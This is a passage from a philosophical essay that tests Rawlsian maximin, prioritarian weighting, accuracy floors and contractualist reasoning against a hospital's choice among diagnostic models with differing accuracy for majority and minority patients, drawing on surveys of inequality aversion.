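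Another reply appeals to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Rawls thinks we violate it if we pass over the worse-off because others would benefit more. Harsanyi answers that if ignoring a small need to meet a large one treats somebody as a means, then ignoring a large need to meet a small one surely does too. A majority patient whom C misdiagnoses could make the same point.

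In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also says that choosing the option with the best worst case makes sense when the person choosing has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

None of these conditions holds for the choice of C over B. The hospital knows that nine in ten patients belong to the majority. Patients care about the 7 extra points of accuracy that B gives the majority. Anyone who accepts C's error rate of 14% can hardly find B's 15% intolerable. The last two conditions fit the choice of B over A better, since an error rate of 25% might well be intolerable and a majority patient would gain only 2 points from having A instead of B.

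Rawls thought extreme trade-offs would rarely arise in a real society because people's prospects are linked. When the better-off prosper under just institutions, their work and investment tend to raise incomes further down, and a policy that helps those at the bottom usually helps the people just above them. Rawls considered the objection that his principle could allow or forbid a billion-dollar gain for the better-off depending on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that he did not intend the principle for such abstract possibilities.

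With predictive models, however, exchanges like this arise from ordinary mathematics. In an earlier example, 90% of majority patients with certain symptoms have the disease and 60% of minority patients do. The minority's outcomes are noisier, so it has the higher risk at any shared prediction between 0.60 and 0.90. Maximin therefore lowers the prediction to 0.60. The last step, from 0.61 to 0.60, lowers the minority's risk by 0.0001 and raises the majority's by 0.0059, which is 59 times as much per patient. With nine majority patients for every minority patient, the total loss is 531 times the total gain. This ratio grows without limit as the final step to 0.60 gets smaller.

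The same thing will happen whenever one group remains the worst served even with the best possible predictions for it. The CT scans and the income data show that the kind of links Rawls describes can exist, but in those cases either both groups gained or the average did, so maximin was not needed to justify the change.

### What the difference principle covers

Rawls's difference principle is narrower than maximin. It says that social and economic inequalities must be to the "greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (*Political Liberalism*, quoted in *A Response*, 2024). Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, make the principle operational by ranking allocations of resources according to maximin.

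Rawls's theory applies to what he calls the basic structure, meaning the major institutions that together shape people's prospects, such as the constitution, property law and the tax system. These institutions distribute primary goods, which are things people need whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls compares what typical people in different social positions, such as an unskilled worker, can expect over a whole life.

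Two requirements take priority over the difference principle. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, and there must be what Rawls calls fair equality of opportunity, meaning that people with similar talents and motivation have similar chances of reaching desirable positions. A society may not give up either to raise the income of the worst-off.

| | Difference principle | Worst-group training |
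|---|---|---|
| Scope | Society's main institutions taken together | One model |
| What it distributes | Primary goods over a lifetime | Accuracy, or a low loss |
| Who counts as worst off | People in the lowest social position | The group with the highest loss |
| What takes priority over it | Basic liberties, then fair opportunity | Nothing |

Worst-group training is in one way closer to Rawls than leximin between individuals would be. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) notes that writers usually read the difference principle as leximin, but Rawls had in mind the average or total benefit to a whole disadvantaged group, which includes more than the very worst-off individuals. Group accuracy is also an average over a group. The other differences between worst-group training and Rawls's theory are harder to reconcile.

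### From a whole society to one model

Several authors have nevertheless applied Rawls to machine learning. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, treats success and error rates as goods to divide between groups, so that each theory of distribution yields its own fairness measure. One option is to attach a value to each outcome and maximise the lowest value. (Leben calls this prioritarian, although it gives the worst-off absolute priority, not just extra weight.) Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, present worst-group optimisation as a Rawlsian solution to algorithmic bias. Wang and colleagues' survey lists group DRO among methods for Rawlsian fairness.

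The difference principle itself could support C only if the hospital's model were part of the basic structure, and by Rawls's account of the principle's scope, it is not. A single system that set everybody's taxes and benefits might be part of it, because no citizen could opt out and it would affect people's whole lives. But a chest X-ray model in one hospital is more like the doctor whom Rawls exempts.

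Accuracy would also have to be a primary good, or a reliable sign of one. Even health is not on Rawls's main list of primary goods, because he classes it as a natural good, which institutions influence but do not directly control. Thomsen notes that in parole decisions a correct prediction can be bad for the prisoner. In an example Leben invented, an algorithm rates the risk that 600 white and 200 Black prisoners will reoffend. Leben's figures imply that it is correct for 92% of the white prisoners and 70% of the Black prisoners, so worst-group training would focus on the Black prisoners. But 50 of the 60 errors about them are low-risk ratings for people who did reoffend. Correcting these errors would raise the group's accuracy by keeping more of its members in prison. That may protect the public, but it would not improve the position of the least advantaged.

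Rawls's theory would support applying maximin to accuracy only if the worst-served group were also the least advantaged. Often it is not, as in the census data, where men were the worst-served group because their incomes were harder to predict.

A developer also could not simply start with the difference principle. If a model helps decide who gets a job, fair equality of opportunity applies first, and if it helps decide who leaves prison, basic liberties may be at stake. Minimising the worst group's loss does not guarantee fair equality of opportunity or basic liberties.

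The last step would be to assume that a society satisfies the difference principle if each of its models does. Suppose that every patient in a hospital uses one model for heart disease and another for lung disease, and that the hospital has two candidates for each:

| | Majority/minority accuracy, unequal model (%) | Majority/minority accuracy, equal model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 95/75 | 80/80 |
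| Lung disease | 75/95 | 80/80 |

Maximin applied to each disease separately picks the equal model both times, which gives everyone an average accuracy of 80%. The two unequal models together would give both groups an average of 85%. Ulrik Franke has criticised Rawlsian algorithmic fairness on the ground that satisfying the difference principle in each part of a system does not guarantee satisfying it overall. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, also argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

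This criticism implies that a developer cannot certify one model as just in Rawls's sense without looking at what the other institutions do. Worst-group training is not always a mistake, however, because if the hospital has only one model, or the same group does worst in all of its models, applying maximin to each model separately can give the same result as applying it overall.

A defender of C might instead appeal to reciprocity in Rawls's later work. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measures mutual advantage against a baseline of equal division, not against what people happen to have in an unjust society. C is the best equal model available. Compared with C, B gives the majority 7 more points and the minority 1 fewer, so the majority does better at the minority's expense. The equal baseline gives minority patients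 some ground for complaint about B and explains why the majority may not be entitled to what it had under A. But Rawls developed the idea for citizens who cooperate throughout their lives under shared institutions. Patients of one hospital have a much weaker relationship, and it is hard to see why that relationship should make the minority's one point outweigh the majority's seven.

A developer can adopt maximin without Rawls's theory, or adapt the rule, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) does by comparing groups' relative gains. But the rule then needs a separate defence against Harsanyi's objections, because the limits Rawls placed on it no longer apply.

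### The hospital's choice behind the veil

Rawls also argues for his principles by imagining people who choose them behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Harsanyi used the same device earlier to argue for maximising average welfare. They disagree largely about what the people behind the veil may assume about their chances of occupying each place in society.

Patients choosing among A, B and C without knowing which group they belong to would face these risks of misdiagnosis:

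| Assumption | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being any patient | 7.0% | 7.8% | 14.0% | A |
| Equal chance of being in either group | 15.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% | B |
| Certain to be in the worse-served group | 25.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% | C |

The first row is Harsanyi's version. It favours A, or E if available, whose risk is only 6.5%. Caution does not change this if each patient needs one diagnosis and all errors are equally bad. The only possible outcomes are then a correct diagnosis and a wrong one, and even the most cautious person will want the lowest chance of a wrong one. Income is different, because a cautious person can accept a lower average in return for a smaller risk of extreme poverty.

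Caution can affect the choice of model if patients use it repeatedly. Over 20 diagnoses, A averages one error for a majority patient and five for a minority patient. Suppose that errors are independent and that the harm to a patient equals the square of the number of errors, so that a fifth error adds much more harm than a first. The average harm is then 4.6 under A, 4.1 under B and 10.2 under C. A cautious person could therefore choose B, but would still have no reason to choose C.

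If the chances are unknown, the answer depends on which decision rule is used. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four. Laplace's rule treats the possibilities as equally likely, which gives the second row if the possibilities are the two groups. Wald's maximin rule gives the third row. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. It picks C if the weight on the best case is below one-eighth, A if the weight is above five-sixths, and B in between. Savage's rule, which minimises the largest regret, also picks B.

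So ignorance alone does not lead to C. Patients behind the veil would also have to focus almost entirely on the worst case, and the hospital, which knows how large the groups are, would need a reason to withhold this from them. One possible reason is that a group's small size should not count against it. But A and C disagree about exactly that, so building it into the veil assumes the answer.

Philosophers still disagree about what people would choose for a whole society. Johan Gustafsson argues that they would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. Even if they are right, their argument is about the basic structure of society, whereas the hospital's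 patients are choosing a diagnostic model.

### What people choose in experiments

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer put groups of students behind a version of the veil and described the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Each group of five discussed four rules for distributing income: raise the lowest income as far as possible, raise the average, raise the average while keeping everyone above a floor, or raise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. The students knew that their pay would depend on the group's choice and on an income class assigned to each of them at random.

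Of 81 groups, 63 chose the average with a floor, 10 the average alone, 7 the average with a limited gap, and only one chose maximin. If people chose among A, B and C in the same way, with a floor of 80% accuracy, they would pick B.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) found more support for giving priority to the worst-off. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of their group. The assistant could either maximise the group's total gain or give priority to the worst-off member. Participants who did not know their own position chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than those who did, and their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference.

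The two results are compatible. People who want to help the worst-off may still want to limit what others have to give up, but they could not express this in the second experiment, which offered only two principles and no option like an average with a floor.

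## Extra weight for the worse off, and minimum standards

Someone who wants to help the worse-served group, but only within limits, can give its errors extra weight or guarantee it a minimum level of accuracy. Both approaches do more than count errors. Utilitarianism holds that the best option is the one with the greatest total benefit, whoever receives it. If all errors are equally bad, a utilitarian prefers A, with 700 errors, to B, with 780, and would choose E, with 650, if the hospital could get it. Minority patients make up a tenth of all patients and suffer more than a third of A's errors, but this does not change the utilitarian's ranking.

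A utilitarian can favour B if an error does more harm to a minority patient than to a majority patient. Prioritarians can favour it even if the harm is the same, because they think preventing a harm matters more when the person it would affect is already worse off.

### How much more a minority error has to count

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) illustrates prioritarianism with two strangers. Tom is at 10 and Ted is at 80 on a scale of well-being, and we can raise either Tom to 20 or Ted to 91. Ted would gain slightly more, but Parfit thinks we should help Tom, who is much worse off.

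Tom's own level matters, not the distance between him and Ted. Parfit compares this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they are, whether or not anyone is below them. A prioritarian would have just as much reason to improve diagnosis for minority patients if the majority's accuracy were also 75%. Narrowing the gap has no value in itself on this view, so the levelling-down objection does not apply.

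If one minority error counts as much as *w* majority errors, B is better than A when *w* is more than 1.8 (180/100), and C is better than B only when *w* is more than 63 (630/10). If E is available, B is the best choice only when *w* is between 3.6 and 63.

Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, place utilitarianism at one end of this range, with a weight of 1, and something like maximin at the other, with an infinite weight. Most prioritarians fall in between. A defender of B therefore does not need to know the exact weight. This helps the defender, because Parfit doubted that differences in how well off people are could be precise even in principle.

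### The Atkinson formula

A fixed weight is only an approximation to prioritarianism. Minority patients are better served at 85% accuracy than at 75%, so a further gain should count for less. Economists often handle this with a formula that Atkinson introduced in 1970 for incomes. With group accuracy as the measure of benefit, it becomes

a* = [0.9 × a₁^(1−ε) + 0.1 × a₂^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)),

where a₁ and a₂ are the majority's and minority's accuracy, and ε is a parameter for aversion to inequality. (When ε is exactly 1, a version with logarithms replaces it.) The result, a*, is the accuracy that would be just as good as the actual figures if both groups had it. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary average. As ε increases, a* moves towards the lower of the two figures.

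| Model | a* at ε = 0 (%) | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.0 | 92.3 | 91.9 | 89.3 |
| B | 92.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| C | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| E | 93.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 91.7 |

B beats A only if a minority error counts more than 1.8 times as much as a majority error. Averaged over the change from A to B, it counts 1.63 times as much when ε is 3, so A wins, and 1.93 times as much when ε is 4, so B wins. The two models tie when ε is about 3.6. B overtakes E when ε is about 9.7. C overtakes B only when ε reaches about 198, because the extra weight shrinks as the majority's accuracy falls towards the minority's.

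These values depend on what level of accuracy counts as zero benefit. Flipping a coin would diagnose half the patients correctly, so it is reasonable to measure benefit as accuracy above 50%. A then gives the groups 45 and 25 points, B gives them 43 and 35, and B is already the better choice at ε = 2. A value of ε therefore means little unless we know how benefit is measured.

### How much people would give up for the worse off

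Health economists have tried to measure how much extra weight the public would give to the worse off. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, asked 1,101 Dutch adults to choose between two health programmes. One group could expect 74 years of healthy life and another group 62. The first programme always added 7 years for the better-off group and 3 for the worse-off group. The second always added 3 years for the better-off group, but the years it added for the worse-off group varied over seven questions, from 8 down to 2.

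The median respondent switched to the first programme when the second offered the worse-off group between 4 and 5 years. At that point, choosing the second programme means giving up about 2.5 of the 10 years the first adds across the two groups. This switching point corresponds to an ε of 5.36 and a weight of about 2.6 on small gains for the worse-off. These figures come from only 472 people, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed their checks on comprehension, speed or consistency.

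Other surveys have produced higher weights. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 244 people and found a median ε of 10.95, which means valuing health gains to the poorest fifth of society six to seven times as highly as gains to the richest fifth. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) found a median of 9.1, and again a weight of six to seven, among the 440 of 965 Americans whose answers could be classified.

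Few of the Americans were close to the median, however. About 41% were strict egalitarians, 33% favoured the rich, and only 21% gave the poor extra but limited weight. Of the 440, 154 picked the second programme every time, even in the last question, where it gave both groups less than the first programme did. Taken literally, they chose levelling down, but some of them may have misunderstood the task. In the Dutch survey, the same pattern made up 19.8% of classifiable responses among people who did badly on the checks, but 4.9% among those who did well.

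Estimates of people's aversion to inequality also depend on the method used. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 studies, found that eight showed an aversion to health inequality, two showed none and five were mixed. For income, *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reports aversion near zero in experiments on transferring money from rich to poor, and much higher aversion in experiments where people chose between whole distributions.

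If the weights from the health surveys applied to diagnostic errors, B would be better than A under the Dutch median of 2.6, but E would be better than both. Under the English and American medians, B would be better even than E. All three medians are far below the 63 needed for C. But if the American ε of 9.1 is put into the formula for accuracy, instead of using the weight, E is slightly ahead of B. The survey questions were also about years of healthy life, and a group with less accurate diagnoses does not necessarily have shorter or less healthy lives.

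People also seem to limit how much accuracy they would give up for fairer algorithms. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, found that support for algorithms that reduce gaps between groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave each of 777 Americans one of four scenarios: medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. The questions on fairness and accuracy offered options ranging from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. Preferences on such trade-offs depended heavily on the scenario. Participants also viewed unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy, so they may not have weighed fairness and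 accuracy as separate goals. Brunettes stood in for any favoured group, and people might answer differently about race or sex.

A survey cannot settle what the weight should be, especially when most respondents belong to the group that would lose accuracy. Dong surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK about using AI to make welfare benefit decisions faster but less accurately. Claimants were less willing to accept AI than non-claimants, and non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be. Surveys are more useful for checking whether many people could accept a proposed weight. They could accept a weight of 2 or 5, but probably not 63.

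### One patient with two possible futures

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that prioritarianism treats a choice between one person's possible futures in the same way as a choice between different people. In their main example, a woman is equally likely to develop a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the time, or a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk. One treatment would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe, and another would cure the slight one. She has to take one treatment before she knows which impairment she will get, and she considers the two treatments equally good.

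Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger choosing for her could reasonably be indifferent too. A prioritarian has to choose the treatment for the very severe impairment, because it would help her in the outcome where she is worse off. In a group where half the people will develop each impairment, Otsuka and Voorhoeve would agree with the prioritarian and treat the very severe one. They treat the two cases differently because a single person accepts a risk in return for her own chance of a benefit, whereas in a group the benefit goes to somebody else.

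The hospital could face a similar problem. Suppose the staff know only that an unconscious patient has a 10% chance of belonging to the minority. Her risk of misdiagnosis is 7.0% under A and 7.8% under B. A rule that counts minority errors double would still select B, because her weighted risk is 9.5 under A and 9.3 under B. It is hard to see how choosing B could be for her benefit.

Porter replies in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that Otsuka and Voorhoeve's example does not clearly count against prioritarians. It seems reasonable to protect the woman from the worse of her two futures, even if she has no preference. This reply is less convincing for the unconscious patient, because a misdiagnosis may leave her equally badly off whichever group she belongs to.

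Agmon and Hitchens give a better answer here. Prioritarians can care about autonomy as well as well-being, and when a choice affects only one person, respecting her autonomy means choosing as she would. The hospital could then use A for the unconscious patient, who would presumably want the lower risk, and B when it chooses a model for all 10,000 patients. Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to rule out this answer by imagining a child too young to have relevant preferences. But Agmon and Hitchens argue that we could then judge how good each future would be for the child only by assuming that certain things are good for everyone, whatever they want or enjoy. Many prioritarians reject that assumption.

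Parfit considers a case in which one of two men, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. Helping whoever is at 80 would give each man an expected level of 50.5, compared with 50 if we helped whoever is at 10. Parfit would still help the man at 10, because we know that someone is at that level. The hospital's choice of model is similar because some patients are certain to belong to the group with the higher error rate. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would also give extra weight to the worse off in such a choice, so their objection does little to weaken the case for B.

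### A floor for every group

As Temkin recounts, Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters about money is that everyone has enough. Roger Crisp later extended this sufficientarian view to well-being. Crisp gives absolute priority to people whose lives are not yet sufficiently good. Among them, a benefit matters more if it is larger, reaches more people or goes to those who are worse off. Above the threshold, nobody has priority.

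If the hospital requires at least 80% accuracy for every group, B, C and E pass. A fails because its accuracy for the minority is 75%, and D also fails. If the hospital then chooses the passing model with the fewest errors, it picks E, or B if E is unavailable. It still needs to compare errors because the minimum alone would also allow a model with 80% accuracy for both groups, which makes 2,000 errors.

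Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which apply the same idea to recall or another rate. Their method gives each group its own threshold and tries many combinations of thresholds. It then discards any model that another model beats on both accuracy and the lowest group rate. The remaining models form a range of options, each with a higher floor and usually lower accuracy than the last.

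The researchers demonstrate this on census income data, where an ordinary model gave women far fewer favourable decisions than men. Requiring equal shares of favourable decisions raised women's share and lowered men's. When they instead set a minimum share for both groups and gradually raised it, women's share rose until it matched men's, after which both rose together. With a lower minimum, women got as many favourable decisions as under the equality rule, while men lost neither favourable decisions nor accuracy.

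A second example uses the true negative rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model classifies correctly. As before, raising the floor improved the rate for the group with the lower rate until the two groups were nearly equal. Both examples show results on the training data because results on new data would have been noisier. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a given level of equality with a floor typically lowers accuracy more than reaching it with an equality rule, because lowering the better-served group's rate does not help meet the floor.

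A useless model can meet a floor on a single rate. A model that flags every patient has 100% recall in both groups, but if a tenth of patients have the disease, it is right only 10% of the time. A hospital that sets a floor on recall therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, or some other measure of the harm they do.

### Choosing the floor

The choice of model depends heavily on where the hospital puts the floor:

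| Floor on group accuracy | Models that pass | Fewest errors | Fewest errors without E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or lower | All | E | A |
| Above 75%, up to 80% | B, C, E | E | B |
| Above 80%, up to 85% | B, C | B | B |
| Above 85%, up to 86% | C | C | C |
| Above 86% | None | None | None |

Raising the floor from 85% to 86% replaces B with C and adds 620 errors in total. Someone who sets the floor at 86% because it sounds slightly safer in effect gives minority errors a weight of at least 63. Even a modest floor can have this effect. If the only options were a model with 95% accuracy for the majority and 79% for the minority, and one with 80% for both, a strict floor of 80% would require the second, which would prevent 10 minority errors and add 1,350 majority errors.

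Mittelstadt and colleagues say that setting the level is a normative decision, which people should make for each use and not leave to mathematical convenience. Public bodies do not always explain such decisions well. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, gives extra weight to treatments for diseases that deprive patients of a large amount of future health. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, points out that NICE has said little about how it chose the severity cutoffs for this extra weight. The Office's survey in England and Wales found that the public would give priority at a substantially lower level of severity than NICE does.

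A floor is easiest to defend if falling below it has an important consequence. If the hospital's doctors correctly diagnose 80% of minority patients without a model, a model with 75% accuracy would make those patients worse off than having no model. A floor of 80% would protect them from that harm, and the hospital could set it by measuring its doctors' accuracy. A round number chosen because it seems respectable has no such justification.

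Sometimes no available model reaches the floor. Suppose the hospital sets it at 90%, which none of the five models achieves for the minority. It could then follow any of several rules:

- Keep as many patients as possible in groups above the floor, and break ties by total errors. This selects E, or A if E is unavailable.
- Minimise the total shortfall, which is the number of points by which each group misses the floor multiplied by the number of patients in it. This selects B, with a shortfall of 5,000, compared with 10,000 for E, 15,000 for A and 40,000 for C.
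- Raise the lowest group as close to the floor as possible. This is maximin again, and selects C.

The idea that everyone should have enough does not determine which of these rules to use. Crisp's principle is closest to minimising the shortfall, since it takes account of how many people are below the threshold and how much they would gain. The hospital could also use a model only for the majority and leave minority patients to its doctors, if the doctors do better and the law allows it.

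### Inequality above the floor

Crisp argues that once people are above the threshold, and so doing well enough, it does not matter more to benefit those who have less. In his example, we can give fine wine in Beverly Hills either to 10 rich people, raising each person's well-being from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising each person's from 90 to 92. He thinks it would be absurd to favour the 10 merely because they are worse off.

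The result in this example depends largely on its numbers. The super-rich would gain a thousand times as much in total, so a prioritarian would favour the rich only if their gains had a weight of more than 1,000. An ε of 10 gives the rich a weight of about 3. Prioritarians can therefore agree that the super-rich should get the wine and still think that the rich have some priority.

Temkin also suspects that the example misleads us about who is worse off. We picture an actor who earns $1 million a film and an actress who earns $20 million, and we assume that both have all they could want. If they do, neither is worse off, and even an egalitarian would have no reason to favour the actor.

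Temkin's own example avoids this problem. He imagines two daughters, Andrea and Becky, who both have excellent lives, though Andrea's is slightly better in every way. Andrea finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, while Becky never finds anything. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He thinks it unfair that Becky has less luck in everything, though he feels no compassion for her, since her life lacks nothing important. The example counts against being indifferent to who benefits once everyone is above a threshold. But prioritarians would favour Becky too, so it does not show whether equality or priority is the reason to favour her.

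The same question arises for models that pass the hospital's floor. Suppose one model has 95% accuracy for the majority and 81% for the minority, and another has 94% and 90%. Both meet the 80% floor and make 640 errors, so a rule that considers only the floor and the total gives no reason to prefer either. But the second makes 90 fewer errors in the minority and 90 more in the majority, which is nine times as large, so any extra weight for the worse-served group would favour it. Indifference between the models is also harder to defend than indifference in the Beverly Hills example, because a patient whose disease the model misses may not have enough, however accurate the model is for the rest of the group.

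## Whether groups or individual people bear the loss

The table of five models describes two groups, but a group's error rate is an average over people who may face very different risks. Model A misdiagnoses 25% of minority patients. Every minority patient could run a 25% risk at each visit, or the model could misdiagnose the same 250 patients every time, perhaps because they have scars that it mistakes for disease, and never err on the other 750.

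The earlier argument for B, which assumed 20 diagnoses per patient, relied on the first reading, where average harm was 4.6 under A and 4.1 under B. But if a model always errs on the same people, those people have 20 errors each and everyone else has none. Average harm is then 28.0 under A and 31.2 under B, so A is better, even though no group's error rate has changed.

### Claims of groups and claims of their members

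None of this would matter if justice were owed to groups as such, because the hospital could then owe the minority group 85% accuracy without owing anything to any particular member.

Some claims belong to groups. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, describe two people, Anna and Beta, whose joint project is worth 20. Anna worked on it one day a week and Beta three. Together they have a claim to the whole 20, though neither does alone, and a fair split gives Anna 5 and Beta 15. The hospital's minority patients have no claim of this kind. They did not produce a stock of correct diagnoses together, and they cannot divide one up afterwards, because one patient's accurate scan does nothing for another whose tumour was missed.

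A better argument for group claims is that errors against some members of a group can harm the others. If people know that a hospital often misdiagnoses members of a minority, even those it would diagnose correctly may stay away. But this harm also falls on individual people, so we can add it to their own complaints without treating the group as a further victim.

Suppose a model corrects 220 of A's 250 minority errors but makes 120 new ones, so that minority accuracy rises to 85%, the same as under B. The 120 members who lost a correct diagnosis surely have a complaint, even if the hospital can answer it. But if the group were the only claimant, these members would have no complaint, because the group would have received everything it was due.

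### The largest complaint before anyone is diagnosed

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which he set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), actions must be justifiable to each person. An act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people cannot add up to a big one.

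In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

To apply this before anyone has a diagnosis, we can give each patient the error rate of their group and compare what each stands to lose:

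| Choice | Each majority patient | Each minority patient | Larger complaint favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 points better off with A | 10 points better off with B | B |
| E or B | 2 points better off with E | 5 points better off with B | B |
| B or C | 7 points better off with B | 1 point better off with C | B |

B wins each comparison under Scanlon's approach, whereas maximin picks C. Scanlon's approach takes into account how much each person would gain or lose, so a minority patient's one-point gain does not outweigh a majority patient's seven-point loss.

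But the comparison ignores the size of the groups. If the hospital had 900,000 majority patients instead of 9,000, B would add 18,000 errors among them to prevent 100 in the minority, and every figure in the table would stay the same. Numbers are easy to ignore in Jones's case because each viewer loses only a few minutes of football. Here majority and minority patients risk the same misdiagnosis, though the choice of model changes a majority patient's probability of it by less.

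The table also gives each person the average risk of their group. Suppose that all 180 of B's extra majority errors fall on 300 patients who have had chest surgery. The error rate for these patients rises from 5% to 65%, while the rate for the other 8,700 majority patients stays the same. B's group error rates are unchanged, but the surgical patients now have the largest individual complaint, a 60-point rise in their error rate, which is a reason to choose A.

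There is no obvious point at which to stop dividing patients into smaller groups. Most diagnostic models always give the same answer for the same scan, so someone who knew every detail of a patient's scan and the patient's true condition would put the risk of error at either 0% or 100%. The hospital knows far less, and it often cannot trust the individual risk that a model reports. Many clinical models are built from datasets too small to give stable individual estimates, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. The hospital therefore has to judge patients' prospects using the categories it has good data for, and its conclusion may depend on which categories those are.

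### Counting the misdiagnosed afterwards

After diagnosis, B has misdiagnosed 180 more majority patients than A would have, and 100 fewer minority patients. Each misdiagnosis does the same harm, so the individual complaints on the two sides are equally strong. The sides differ only in how many people have a complaint.

Scanlon allows numbers to break such a tie. If we can save either one stranger or two others from the same harm, he thinks we should save the two. Otherwise the second of the two could object that their presence had made no difference. In the hospital, 100 of the majority patients match the 100 minority patients, and the other 80 break the tie in favour of A. The same reasoning favours B over C, since B has 630 people on its side and C has 10.

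John Taurek denied that numbers matter even here. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a drug that can save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin because, he argued, nobody experiences five deaths, and each of the five stands to lose only what David does. A hospital that followed him would toss a coin between A and B, and between B and C. Taurek is right that no patient suffers 630 misdiagnoses, but each of the 630 patients suffers one, and a hospital that tosses a coin gives no weight to 620 of them.

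Broome (1998) accepts part of this in *Kamm on fairness*. When we can save either one person or five, he thinks tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five without tossing because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. On this view, choosing A outright is unfair to the 100 minority patients, who get no chance of the model that would have served them. Avoiding 80 errors may outweigh that unfairness, but this is less clear than in the choice between one and five.

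### Prospects against outcomes

The case for B over A is much stronger when we compare people's prospects than when we count outcomes. Philosophers disagree about which to use. A common argument for prospects is that a vaccine programme can be justified to everyone if it improves everyone's chances, even though it will kill a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. This argument does little to support B, because moving from A to B worsens majority patients' prospects. They have nothing to gain from the change unless they may need the same kind of protection on some other occasion.

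Those who judge the choice by its outcomes point out that the hospital already knows roughly how many people B will misdiagnose, though not who they are. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that if we know what we would choose with full information, we should choose it now. By this reasoning, if the hospital would pick A after seeing a list of the 180 and the 100, it should not pick B merely because it lacks the list.

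Luck can also affect how we justify a loss afterwards. Spiekermann argues in *Good Reasons for Losers* that people who lose from a social risk should get a reason to accept the result. On this view, an equal chance beforehand is not enough, and it must also be true that the result could easily have gone the other way. The hospital could honestly say this to a patient with a borderline scan, but not to the surgical patients, because their scars made B's errors predictable to anyone who had checked.

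### When a smaller claim counts

In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve proposes a compromise between comparing individuals' claims one at a time and adding them all up. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Voorhoeve sets aside any claim that is too weak relative to the strongest one competing with it, and adds up the rest. On this view, preventing any number of mild headaches could not justify letting someone die, but preventing enough cases of severe disability might.

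If we measure claims by each patient's prospects, and give no extra weight yet to the worse off, 9,000 majority patients have a claim to 2 points each (18,000 in total) and 1,000 minority patients have a claim to 10 points each (10,000 in total). A is better than B if the majority's claims count, and B is better if a claim one-fifth as large as a minority patient's is too weak to count. When B is compared with E, each minority patient's claim is only 5 points, so B is better only if a claim two-fifths as large is also too weak. B is better than C either way, because the majority's claims are both stronger and more numerous.

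Voorhoeve treats a claim as too weak to count if its holder could not permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's competing claim. No one may let a stranger die to cure their own headache. But most people would probably think that a majority patient may refuse to raise their own risk of a missed disease by 2 points to lower a stranger's by 10. If that is right, the majority's claims count, and B is justified only if being worse off makes the minority patients' claims more than 1.8 times as strong as they would otherwise be. The threshold is the same for prioritarians.

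Judging by outcomes is simpler. If everyone's possible harm is the same, no claim is too weak to count, and 180 outweighs 100.

### Whether equal rates give people equal chances

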